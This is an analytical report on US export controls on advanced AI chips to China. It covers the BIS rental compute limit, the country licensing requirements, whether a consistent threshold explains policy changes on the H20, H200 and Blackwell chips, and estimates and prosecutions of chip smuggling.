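
| Chip | TPP | Most chips within the limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,403 |
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 757 |
| MI325X | 20,918 | 573 |
| B200 | about 36,000 | about 333 |

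DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which totalled about 32.4 million TPP, or 2.7 times the limit. A company with 757 H200s could still train such a model, but it would take up to 2.7 times as long. The H200's better links and memory might shorten that somewhat.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says it aims to keep American chips out of data centres with enough computing power to train or run advanced models. The limit mainly restricts those who want to train a large model quickly, and leaves plenty of room for running advanced models. One server with eight H200s has enough memory to run V3, and 757 H200s would fill more than 90 such servers. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider challenging the figure and the way BIS adds up sites during the public comment period, which ends on 19 January 2027.

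The limit applies to each data centre or linked group of data centres, not to the total a Chinese company rents. A company could rent 700 H200s at each of ten unconnected sites from ten different operators, if the sites had few other Chinese customers. It could easily run copies of a model at all ten. Training one model across all ten would be harder, partly because the connections between them are slow and partly because the sites might then count as linked.

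### Five countries and the end of the Diffusion Rule

The second main part of the rule applies to certain countries, whoever the customer is. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. Megaspeed, which US officials suspect of passing on Nvidia chips, is based in Singapore. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries to the list.

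Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt from this requirement if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). They are still subject to the limit on renting. An American cloud company can therefore bring chips into Malaysia without a licence, but it needs one if it is going to rent more than 12,000,000 TPP of them to Chinese companies. A Malaysian competitor needs a licence for the chips even if it has no Chinese customers.

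BIS also threatened governments that tolerate evasion. It may restrict imports from their countries, require more licences or downgrade their status in the export control system.

The rule also repealed the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, but the text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, and companies were unsure which parts still mattered. The repeal removed a control on exporting the weights of certain AI models, along with several licence exceptions. BIS kept its worldwide jurisdiction over advanced chips made abroad with American technology.

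The Diffusion Rule's national quotas are gone, so BIS now limits quantity mainly through the 50% cap on sales to China and the 12,000,000 TPP limit on rentals. BIS has also made it harder for companies in countries subject to licensing to have advanced chips of their own design made abroad. Factories and packaging firms must presume that such a chip is a controlled data-centre chip, and BIS has reduced the ways to show otherwise.

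Nvidia began restricting rentals before the government did. A week before the rule came out, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported that the company was imposing a 51% non-Chinese quota on its overseas cloud partners. If Nvidia measures this in chips, a site with 10,000 H200s could still rent 4,900 to Chinese customers, whereas BIS now requires a licence for more than 757. Nvidia's quota would be stricter than the BIS rule only for sites with fewer than about 1,545 H200s.

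Suppliers have gone further than the rule requires. Nanos and colleagues cite a report by the Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia asked the firms that build its AI servers to stop shipping them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Dell and Supermicro are reportedly not filling existing orders from customers in the region. Some data centre operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia hardware, and lenders have suspended financing for such projects.

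## Does any single threshold explain these decisions?

A government can change its export rules often and still be consistent if it meets two conditions. At any one time, it must treat a sale that would give China more dangerous computing power at least as strictly as one that would give it less. When it changes its mind about a sale, some fact about the danger must have changed in a direction that supports the new decision. For example, evidence that a chip is more useful than people thought cannot justify lifting a ban on its sale.

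The second condition is harder to apply because BIS has named two kinds of danger. Some dangers are absolute: an amount of compute that is enough to help design a weapon is still enough after American companies build bigger data centres, and better algorithms may reduce the amount needed. Limits based on these dangers should stay where they are or tighten. Losing the lead in AI is a relative danger. It shrinks for any given chip as American developers move on to better ones, so limits based on it can loosen. An official who can choose either kind of reason afterwards can justify almost any change, so a fair test has to hold one rule fixed and check which decisions fit it.

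### A fixed limit for each chip

The simplest rule would be a single speed above which Washington blocks exports. That threshold would have to lie between the speeds of the fastest chip China could get and the slowest chip BIS refused. The table gives both chips, with TPP in brackets. The last row leaves out chips that Nvidia made only for China.

| Period | Fastest chip open to China | Slowest chip refused |
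| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2022 to October 2023 | H800 (15,832) | A100 (4,992) |
| October 2023 to April 2025 | H20 (2,368) | A100 (4,992) |
| April to July 2025 | None of these | H20 (2,368) |
| July to December 2025 | H20 (2,368) | A100 (4,992) |
| Since January 2026 | MI325X (20,918) | B200 (about 36,000) |

No speed limit fits the first year, because BIS allowed exports of the H800 but refused the much slower A100, which had faster links to other chips. For the next 18 months, any limit between 2,368 and 4,992 works. In April 2025 the limit would have had to fall below 2,368, and by January 2026 it would have had to rise above 20,918, almost nine times as high.

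The government had stopped the H20 because of its memory and links. No combined limit on processing speed, memory bandwidth and link speed could catch the H20 without also catching the H200, whatever weight each measure gets. The H200 is 6.7 times as fast as the H20, has 20% more memory bandwidth and has equally fast links.

BIS has also treated the H800 more strictly than the more powerful H200. It refused exports of the H800 in October 2023, then made the H200 eligible 27 months later, even though the H200 has the same TPP, 43% more memory bandwidth and more than twice the link speed. The H800 probably still can't qualify, because the 50% cap depends on American sales and Nvidia had few if any American customers for it.

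In those 27 months, people mostly learned that the H800 was better than they had thought. Representative John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China, said in a January 2026 letter that Nvidia's engineers had helped DeepSeek "achieve frontier AI capabilities" on H800s, according to MeriTalk. If the danger is absolute, that evidence is a reason to keep chips of this class away from China.

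Published figures for the size of the change vary widely. TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) put the H200's performance at 13 times the H20's, but it included the speed gained by skipping zeros only for the H200. Comparing the two chips on the same basis gives 6.7. McGuire's *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* also described chips 13 times more powerful than before, apparently by dividing the new limit of 21,000 by 1,600, the lowest TPP in the 2023 limits.

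### A set distance behind the American frontier

A limit that moves with American technology explains these decisions better. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026) describes a reported plan to sell China chips "about 18 months behind the state of the art". In The Star's *Does Trump's Nvidia chip flip reveal anxieties on both sides* (2026), Ray Wang of the research company SemiAnalysis similarly called the H200 decision a form of "calibrated containment strategy", broadly in line with the administration's practice of allowing lower-tier chips.

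The H200 fits this rule well because it was Nvidia's best chip 18 months before President Trump announced the sales in December 2025. The rule also explains the decision on the H800, which was as fast as the fastest American chip of its day. The next table compares each chip with Nvidia's leading chip at the time of the decision, which was the H100 in 2023 and the B200 afterwards.

| Decision | Speed | Memory bandwidth | Link speed |
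| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H800 refused, October 2023 | 100% | 100% | 44% |
| A800 refused, October 2023 | 32% | 61% | 44% |
| H20 stopped, April 2025 | 7% | 50% | 50% |
| H20 released, July 2025 | 7% | 50% | 50% |
| H200 made eligible, January 2026 | 44% | 60% | 50% |

BIS refused the A800 when it was about as far behind the frontier as the H200 was in January 2026. (Compared with the B300, which Nvidia also sold by then, the H200 would be further behind on paper, mainly because the B300 is very fast at 4-bit arithmetic.) The H20 decisions are harder to explain with a single threshold. The H20 was much further behind than the H200, but Washington blocked its export, then allowed it three months later, although Nvidia's leading generation had not changed.

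The rule has also failed to predict policy on Blackwell so far. American buyers moved to Blackwell in early 2025, so the first of these chips were 18 months old by the second half of 2026. The administration still refuses to allow their sale to China, and Congress is close to barring them for at least another 18 months. January's numerical limits stay fixed unless BIS changes them. McGuire accepts that the regulation contains no sliding scale but worries that its logic could be used to justify one. He calculates that if BIS applied the same 50% cap to Nvidia's GB300 in 2027, China could buy 2.5 million of them, which would raise the compute it installs that year by more than 1,000% compared with relying on Chinese chips alone.

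Officials have also described the gap between exported chips and Nvidia's best differently over time. In July 2025, Lutnick defended the H20 as only the fourth-best chip. Five months later, the president cleared the H200, which the law firm ArentFox Schiff describes as Nvidia's second most powerful.

A chip's age is a poor guide to what a large buyer can do with it. The Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) found that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented AI clusters still ran mainly on Hopper chips in December 2025. It estimated that a Chinese laboratory could match an American Blackwell training cluster with H200s for about 50% more. A government that wanted such a cluster would probably pay the extra.

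### One step ahead of the best Chinese chip

Lutnick gave another standard in the same month, according to Quartz. He wanted to stay "one step ahead of what they can build" so that Chinese companies would keep buying American chips. Under this standard, the limit rises as Huawei's chips improve, and selling a chip that China could nearly make itself adds little danger.

China's best chip in 2025 was Huawei's Ascend 910C. The Institute for Progress estimates that the H200 has about 32% more processing power and 50% more memory bandwidth than the 910C, which puts the 910C at roughly 12,000 TPP and 3,200 gigabytes a second. The H200 is arguably one step ahead of the 910C. January's limits of 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes a second go further, at 75% above the 910C's processing power and about double its bandwidth.

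The H20 has only a fifth of the 910C's computing speed, but its memory is 25% faster. A rule based on computing speed would never have stopped the H20, though one based on memory might have. Moolenaar made that case in a July 2025 letter published by the House Select Committee on the CCP (the Chinese Communist Party), in which he found the H20 far better for running models than the chips available at scale in China. But the H200's memory is faster still, and no better Chinese chip came out between April 2025 and January 2026 to justify the change in policy. Huawei was already using the 910C in its CloudMatrix system in April 2025, and the 910C was still China's best chip that December.

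Officials may have changed their minds about how good Huawei's systems were and how many it could make. A second Moolenaar letter, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) four days after the H200 announcement, quotes a Bloomberg report on the White House's reasoning. According to the report, officials had concluded that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a 384-chip system, performed as well as Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell system, and they expected Huawei to be able to make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026.

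This is the best security explanation for the H200 decision, because it relies on a change in the facts that would support the decision. Moolenaar disputes that change. He writes that Huawei's system needs more than five times as many chips to win the comparison, and that TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix had made critical parts of the 910C outside China. The forecast of a few million chips was also far higher than those other analysts were using. If officials believed it, the decision was consistent but may have rested on a mistake. They have not published their analysis, which Moolenaar asked to see.

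In August 2025, Moolenaar proposed keeping the principle but tightening it into a "rolling technical threshold", in a letter published by the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025). BIS would allow exports only of chips that are at most marginally better than the best one China makes in commercially relevant numbers, measured on speed, density, links and memory. Intelligence agencies would assess the Chinese chips once a year. Without the condition on commercial numbers, Huawei could raise the limit by building a handful of excellent prototypes.

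### A limit on China's total compute

A per-chip rule cannot control quantity. One H200 adds as much to China's total processing power as 6.7 H20s. If all 879,868 chips that BIS had approved by May 2026 were H200s, they would equal about 5.9 million H20s. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thinks quantity matters most. In its view, selling China several million chips of the H200's class would be a very different policy from selling it a few hundred thousand.

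January's 50% cap comes closest to such a rule. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) estimates that China could buy 850,000 H200s, which is half of what American customers bought if they took 85% of the roughly two million Nvidia had sold. Adding AMD's MI325X brings the total to the equivalent of about 890,000 H200s, and if BIS licensed every eligible type of chip, it would be 2.3 million. McGuire assumes that Americans bought all two million H200s and gets a cap of one million, plus perhaps another million H100s.

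A rough estimate shows how these numbers affect the national ratio. AI Frontiers puts the American advantage in total compute at between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1. CNAS cites an estimate that Nvidia had sold 4.3 million H100s and H200s by the end of 2025, and the Institute for Progress estimates that Hopper chips made up slightly over a third of the combined compute of Hoppers and Blackwells. Together these figures suggest the United States had Nvidia chips equal to about 10 million H200s. At 10 to 1, China would have had the equivalent of one million. Another 890,000 would cut the American advantage to about 5 to 1, and another 2.3 million, instead, would cut it to about 3 to 1. Counting chips from Google and other companies would make the drop somewhat smaller.

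A cap that allows the ratio to halve does not preserve it. The cap may instead be meant to keep the ratio above a much lower level, since the rule's stated aim is only that China's capabilities should not exceed America's.

Critics of the cap tend to overlook that the H200 allowance has almost stopped growing, while total American compute has historically tripled every year. CNAS, which opposes the sales, concedes that the American lead would widen again if exports stayed fixed. So the US could keep a large long-run lead under this policy, provided BIS never extends it to Blackwell.

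AI Frontiers and Moolenaar both propose a ratio of total US to Chinese compute. AI Frontiers suggests aiming for 8 or 9 to 1, which would allow some exports. Moolenaar wants to hold China to 10% of the American total, counting both Chinese-made and imported chips. On the rough figures above, his rule would have allowed no H200 exports in January 2026, and neither proposal would have allowed 890,000.

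### Revenue and trade talks

Perhaps there was no security threshold, and the administration sold access to chips for money or concessions. It took a 15% share of H20 revenue and a 25% tariff on the H200 when it loosened the controls on those chips, and neither payment makes the chips less dangerous.

CNAS noticed that the H200 and the MI325X are the only chips that are both eligible under January's rule and subject to the tariff. It assumes the administration will license only those two. If so, a Chinese company could buy an H200 but not an H100, which has the same processing speed but slower memory, because the government would collect no tariff on the H100.

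Revenue doesn't explain the whole policy. A 25% charge on the $2.4 billion of Hopper products Nvidia sold in its one strong quarter comes to $600 million. TechInsights put unconstrained Chinese demand at $40 billion to $50 billion, which would bring in $10 billion or more, but a government seeking that revenue would not cap the number of chips or block Blackwell sales. The charge also works against the aim of winning customers from Huawei. ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) supports the sales because they move money from Chinese chipmakers to American research, but opposes the charge because it undermines that transfer.

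The evidence for trade bargaining is more direct. Lutnick tied the H20's release to the deal on rare-earth magnets, and the report carried by GDN Online noted that Nvidia's chief executive had met Trump a few days earlier. But according to Pekingnology's *U.S. greenlighted H20 chips export on its own initiative, China says*, China's commerce ministry said that Washington had already lifted other restrictions under an agreement reached in London, and had then approved H20 exports on its own initiative. Each side had reasons for its version. Lutnick needed to show that the United States had gained something, and Beijing would not want to look as if it had made concessions to get a chip it was about to discourage its companies from buying.

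Later decisions are harder to explain this way. The Institute for Progress notes that Trump denied China the B30A, a cut-down Blackwell chip, in trade negotiations in 2025, so he was not willing to trade every chip. Wang (2026) reported in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole* that the administration tightened the rules on renting chips in November 2026, shortly before Trump was due to meet President Xi Jinping. China's commerce ministry threatened to retaliate, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

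If loosening counts as a concession and tightening counts as collecting something to give away at the meeting, the bargaining theory fits every possible decision, so it can't explain why the administration chose one over another. Morrison Foerster points to a more ordinary explanation for November, which is the worldwide attention to chip diversion at the time and the prospect of aggressive questioning by Congress.

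Bargaining therefore explains the July 2025 decision well, since the responsible official gave that reason himself, and it plausibly explains part of the December 2025 decision. It is a weak explanation for the limits on Blackwell chips and on renting.

### The same compute, bought or rented

If BIS licensed a Chinese company to buy 100,000 H200s, a number between those approved for Alibaba and Tencent, the chips would total about 1.58 billion TPP. That is 132 times the 12 million TPP above which a data centre abroad needs a licence to rent to Chinese companies.

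The comparison is weaker than it sounds because it sets the number of chips a licence covers against the number allowed without one. A buyer in China needs a licence for even one H200, while a renter can use 757 without a licence. Judged by when a licence is required, BIS is stricter about buying than renting.

Once a company has to apply for a license, the review standard matters most. For H200s the standard is nominally the same, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews both purchases in China and rentals abroad case by case. For Blackwell chips, a company that wants to install 10,000 B200s in Shanghai faces a presumption of denial, but an application to rent them in Japan gets case-by-case review under the November rule. BIS said the rule was "further aligning" remote access with the controls on shipments, but the two are still not closely aligned for the newest chips.

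One sensible reason to be more lenient about renting is that the operator keeps the chips and can cut a customer off. In his August 2025 letter, Moolenaar argued that American cloud companies could log each job and block military users. By the same reasoning, an H200 that a Chinese company owns in Malaysia should worry BIS more than a rented one but less than one in China. Yet of the three, only the chip owned in Malaysia faces a presumption of denial.

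McGuire suggests that this arrangement keeps Chinese companies from using American chips to compete with American cloud providers in other countries. He adds that it also ensures they use the chips inside China, for training and other sensitive work. The arrangement makes sense as industrial policy but is backwards as a security rule.

Sales inside the United States are a plainer gap. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) gives the example of Aivres, the American affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the Entity List. Aivres can buy AI chips without a licence, and it was a main supplier to Megaspeed.

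The November rule also makes the licences to buy harder to justify. If 12,000,000 TPP is enough to train or run advanced models, as the Bureau of Industry and Security maintains, then whether a licence for 132 times as much is safe depends entirely on the customer and the licence's conditions.

### The case for the administration

Defenders can reasonably explain part of this by pointing to technological progress. If the compute behind leading models doubles every six months, which is Ansari's figure, it grew about 23-fold between the refusal of the H800 and the rule on the H200. A cluster that could train a leading model in 2023 would be far too small in 2026, which is a relevant change for someone worried about the American lead. But progress at that rate doesn't explain why Washington went from stopping the H20 in April 2025 to allowing a chip 6.7 times as fast in January 2026, because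 the same trend gives growth of only about 2.8 times over those nine months.

Case-by-case review lets officials treat a games company differently from a military laboratory, which no limit on chips can do. Officials can consistently approve one buyer and refuse another for the same chip if the second would misuse it. The Atlantic Council's *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership* reports that, on the morning of Trump's H200 announcement, prosecutors in Houston announced that they had broken up a ring smuggling H100s and H200s to China. The two announcements are consistent if the licence, with its checks on the buyer, makes a sale acceptable.

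That defence works only if officials can tell the buyers apart and keep them apart afterwards, but BIS can check little inside China. CNAS cites research showing that nearly three-quarters of the organisations that won multiple AI contracts from the Chinese military were civilian firms with no declared state ownership. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* describes dozens of military tenders for tools built on DeepSeek's models. Even perfect control over who has the chips would not stop an army from using models that others trained on them.

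The conditions on supply are meant to ensure that China gets only chips that Americans can spare, but there were few of those in early 2026. The H200 and Blackwell are made on the same TSMC production lines, and TSMC's chief executive had said that advanced capacity was about three times short of demand. The Institute for Progress calculated that, if manufacturers cannot make more of the relevant high-bandwidth memory, producing 100,000 H200s for China delays about 75,000 B200s. Those B200s would total 2.7 billion TPP against the H200s' 1.58 billion, so the United States gives up 1.7 units of processing power for each one China gains.

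McGuire argues that, given the shortage, enforcing the supply condition will block most or all of the exports, but the condition protects nobody unless BIS enforces it. He therefore calls the policy "strategically incoherent". His argument is strong for new production, but it would not apply to H200s that Nvidia already had in stock.

Finally, vagueness can be useful to a government. Nvidia built the A800, H800 and H20 because BIS had published exact limits to design for. An unpublished threshold is harder to design around and gives the government more to offer in a negotiation. CNAS describes January's rule as "a statement of current policy, rather than a hard constraint", because the administration can change it or approve exports above the threshold at any time.

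Outsiders, including Beijing, cannot tell a secret threshold from no threshold. Zongyuan Zoe Liu argues in CFR's *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia's H200 Chips to China* that the reversals have taught China to expect the United States to back down, which weakens any future threat. In the same piece, Michael Horowitz writes that China could respond to the H200 offer by demanding Blackwell. Ambiguity helps a negotiator with a reputation for holding firm, but the administration gave in on the H20 after three months.

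### Where the inconsistency lies

The policy changed direction in July 2025. Until then, nearly every change to the chip limits had tightened them, in line with the aim that Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, set in 2022 to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies. BIS pursued that aim with poor measures, and Nvidia twice designed chips to get around them. The April 2025 letter on the H20 was another tightening, even though the Trump administration sent it. It treated the H20 differently than BIS had in 2023, but this was a late correction to a consistent policy.

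The releases of the H20 and the H200 cannot be repairs of the same kind, because they allowed exports that earlier decisions had blocked. No published fact about the H20 changed between April and July 2025, but the government's aim shifted from the largest possible lead to a smaller one that would keep Chinese developers using American technology. AI Frontiers describes this as a return to the American approach before 2022, when officials were content to stay a generation or two ahead. A government is entitled to change its aims, but this one kept the earlier security language. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) concludes that the H200 decision helps Chinese firms make up for their shortage of compute without achieving its ostensible aim.

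The uneven treatment of different buyers at the same time is a smaller problem and easier to fix. BIS could review Chinese subsidiaries abroad at least as favourably as buyers in China, count the subsidiaries' chips towards the cap, and apply one standard to renting and buying Blackwell chips. Regulating sales inside the United States would probably require a different legal power. Officials could make these changes without agreeing on how large the American lead should be.

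A limit on total compute would best fit the stated concern with leadership, but BIS would have to know how much compute China has. AI Frontiers lists what analysts would need to estimate, including legal imports, smuggled chips, Chinese production and how long chips last. The administration put Huawei's 2025 output at 200,000 chips, while SemiAnalysis put it at about 800,000. If all of those chips were 910Cs, the difference would equal roughly 450,000 H200s, almost half the compute that a 10-to-1 rule would have allowed China to own.

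## How many restricted chips have reached China?

Smugglers had probably brought the equivalent of several hundred thousand H100s into China by the end of 2025, and perhaps more than a million by late 2026. Nobody has counted the chips, so published estimates rely on court papers, market reporting and trade statistics, and the totals depend heavily on guesses about how much smuggling goes undetected.

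Sources variously count chips, dollars or gigawatts. The usual unit for comparing them is the H100-equivalent, which ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* defines as a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic divided by the H100's. An H200 counts as 1, an A100 as 0.32 and an H20 as 0.15. A B200 counts as roughly 2.3 or 2.5, depending on which of Nvidia's published speeds one uses. Like TPP, the unit ignores memory, so it undervalues the H20.

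### Estimates built up from known cases

CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimated that about 140,000 smuggled chips reached China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The think tank modelled small orders through shell companies and larger ones through cloud companies acting as fronts, running the model many times with random values for unknown inputs, such as the number of fronts and the size of their orders. At the median estimate, smuggled chips made up about 10% of the training compute China acquired that year, with a range of 1% to 40%.

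As a rough check, CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' stated stock implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS calls this data patchy and probably unreliable, since a seller can advertise chips it doesn't have.

*Diversion and resale* (2026), a later study by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the equivalent of 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The actual number of chips is lower, about 466,000, because Epoch AI thinks roughly half of those smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, which are more powerful than H100s.

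Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. It first listed the publicly alleged cases, which came to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced that number to account for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then scaled it up to include undetected smuggling. The estimate depends most on this last step. If 150,000 of those H100-equivalents reached China and made up a quarter of all smuggling, the total would be 600,000. The total would be 1.5 million if they made up a tenth, and about 190,000 if they made up 80%. Nobody has measured what share of chip smuggling is detected. Epoch AI's central guess is a quarter, partly because investigators detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud.

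The other approach starts from the market inside China, where selling these chips is legal, so journalists can find sellers. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of sellers in 2024 (38 to 150) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (about 200 to 12,000), and did a similar calculation for 2025. The median estimate was 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the case list.

ChinaTalk's estimate for the same period is 452,000. The three estimates support one another less than they appear to, because ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure for 2024 and Epoch AI also took its range for sales per seller from CNAS. If CNAS misjudged the size of a typical seller, all three are probably wrong in the same direction.

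Epoch AI's case list is also top-heavy. Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, supply 252,000 of its 282,000 H100-equivalents, and neither has gone to trial.

By Epoch AI's reckoning, smuggled chips made up about a third of China's compute at the end of 2025 but only 3% of the world's. This helps make sense of Nvidia's description of smuggling as "a drop in the bucket", which appears in Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. A quantity that hardly shows in Nvidia's sales can be very large for China. (A third also implies that China had nearly two million H100-equivalents in all, about twice what AI Frontiers' 10-to-1 ratio gives when applied to American stocks of Nvidia chips alone.)

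### Estimates from prices, customs records and electricity

The Financial Times' *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* covered the three months after Washington stopped H20 sales in April 2025. One distributor told its reporters "there's no shortage," and they saw restricted chips advertised openly on Chinese social media, along with pictures of packaged servers.

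Epoch AI converts the $1 billion to about 24,000 chips, 55% of them B200s. Counting each B200 as 2.5 and the rest as 1 gives 24,000 × (0.55 × 2.5 + 0.45), or about 44,000 H100-equivalents. At that pace, 176,000 would arrive in a full year, well under half of the 480,000 Epoch AI estimates for 2025. The newspaper may have seen only part of the market, or Epoch AI may have overestimated unobserved smuggling. Some of the newspaper's chips probably also belong to the Supermicro case, so adding the two would count them twice.

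Trade statistics provide a check that doesn't rely on smugglers' accounts. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. If the whole $3.2 billion gap consisted of AI servers at the prices in the Financial Times and Supermicro cases, it would represent 140,000 to 180,000 H100-equivalents shipped through Malaysia alone.

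Trade figures for Taiwan, where most AI servers come from, show a similar gap. Nanos and colleagues, writing for SemiAnalysis, report that China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan does. Most of the gap is innocent, because China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it was shipped. A Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia therefore counts as trade from Taiwan to China only in China's figures. The category also includes ordinary servers, which need no licence. But the units arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 on average, far too much for ordinary servers.

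SemiAnalysis estimates the suspicious trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 per eight-chip server, $11 billion would buy 27,500 servers, or 220,000 chips. These would be equivalent to 220,000 H100s if all were Hoppers, or 550,000 H100s if all were B200s. SemiAnalysis believes even more chips reach China by re-export from the United States.

Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* on 12 November that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China, not counting chips Nvidia designed to comply with US rules. This overall figure is the highest of the detailed estimates. Nanos and colleagues repeated it in December.

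Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts the 1.5 gigawatts to as many as 1.5 million chips, or one kilowatt per chip. The Supermicro case suggests that each chip needs slightly more. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, calculates that the servers in that case would need over 100 megawatts, and Epoch AI estimates that they held about 80,000 chips. That is at least 1.25 kilowatts per chip, so 1.5 gigawatts would power about 1.2 million chips. These would equal 1.2 million H100s if they were all Hoppers, or about 2.1 million if the share of Blackwells were the same as in the Supermicro case.

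SemiAnalysis tracks Nvidia's production and compares it with the data centres it can find outside China. If it missed a large data centre in Thailand or Indonesia, it could count the chips there as smuggled. It sells the underlying data to subscribers, so outsiders can't easily check how it dealt with this problem. Still, its total is not absurdly high. If smuggling had continued at the rate Epoch AI gives for 2025, the running total would have reached about 1.1 million H100-equivalents by November 2026.

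The first four rows of the table use Epoch AI's conversions and the rest use the arithmetic above. Brackets hold 90% ranges.

| Source | Period | Published figure | H100-equivalents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| ChinaTalk | To end of 2025 | 378,000 chips | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | To end of 2025 | 466,000 chips | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) |
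| Financial Times | April–July 2025 | $1 billion | 44,000 |
| Juniewicz, Malaysia only | 2024–2025 | $3.2 billion | 140,000–180,000 |
| Nanos and colleagues, trade data | 2026 | $11 billion | 220,000–550,000 |
| Patel and colleagues | To November 2026 | 1.5 gigawatts | 1.2–2.1 million |

Culper Research, a short seller that profits if Nvidia's shares fall, claims that smuggling may account for over $43 billion of Nvidia's revenue in its 2026 financial year (cited in Zitron, 2026, *The Hater's Guide To Megaspeed*). At the Supermicro case's price of about $31,000 a chip, that would be almost 1.4 million chips in a year, nearly double the top of Epoch AI's range for 2025.

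### Why the count is so uncertain

Court cases cover only the smuggling that investigators caught, often long afterwards. In September 2026 a grand jury indicted the owner of EarthMade Computer, a small Californian supplier, for exports in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's list, published five months earlier, did not include the case. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) reports that one order was for 27 servers at about $7.6 million. At that price, the $300 million in the indictment would buy around 1,070 servers, or 8,500 chips if each server held eight. This would add only 3% to Epoch AI's case total, but an operation of that size stayed out of public view for about two years.

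Nvidia's sales records don't show how many restricted chips have reached China, because they mainly show the first buyer. Nvidia sells most of its chips to companies that build servers, which sell them to data centres and cloud companies, and some of those buyers resell them. A sale to a server maker in Taiwan looks the same in Nvidia's accounts whether the server ends up in Japan or China.

Public records inside China reveal very little. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit trade, searched six months of Chinese procurement records and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million. It also found 50 suspicious shipments, worth $13.4 million, in trade data for 2023 to 2025. The group says these figures almost certainly understate the trade, because it counted only chips that the documents named.

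Analysts can also mistake rented chips for smuggled ones. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) describes research that found traces of Blackwell hardware in Chinese models. Such traces may show which chip a developer used but not where it was, and the developer may have rented it lawfully abroad. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips make up almost half of China's AI compute, whereas Epoch AI's estimate of a third covers only smuggled chips.

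Financial filings can sometimes show that restricted chips are in China. According to Grunewald, Chinese filings trace banned Nvidia servers from the subsidiary of a company that sells liquor online to a drone distributor, which rents them out inside China to Moonshot AI, the maker of the Kimi models. Moonshot disputes the filings.

### The main prosecutions

These are the largest cases with public figures, and some smaller ones. All remain allegations except the Hao Global case, whose figure comes from a plea deal.

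| Case | First charges or arrests | Size | Position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aperia and others, Singapore | February 2025 | $390 million | Aperia's chief executive has pleaded not guilty |
| ALX Solutions, California | August 2025 | About 1,600 H100s | Two arrests |
| Hao Global, Houston | December 2025 | 1,776 H100s | Plea deal |
| Supermicro, New York | March 2026 | $2.5 billion | New indictment on 8 December 2026 |
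| EarthMade, California | September 2026 | More than $300 million | Owner arrested on 1 October 2026 |
| B300 servers, Taiwan | Reported December 2026 | 74 servers in China, 56 intercepted | Indictments |

In most of these cases, prosecutors say restricted servers passed through intermediaries in a third country, usually in Southeast Asia, with false information about the final customer.

The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced that EarthMade's owner, Greg Lui, faces one count each of conspiracy to violate the export laws, smuggling, and conspiracy to launder money. The indictment alleges that the servers went through Malaysia and Singapore without the required licences, and that EarthMade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies in the first ten months of 2024.

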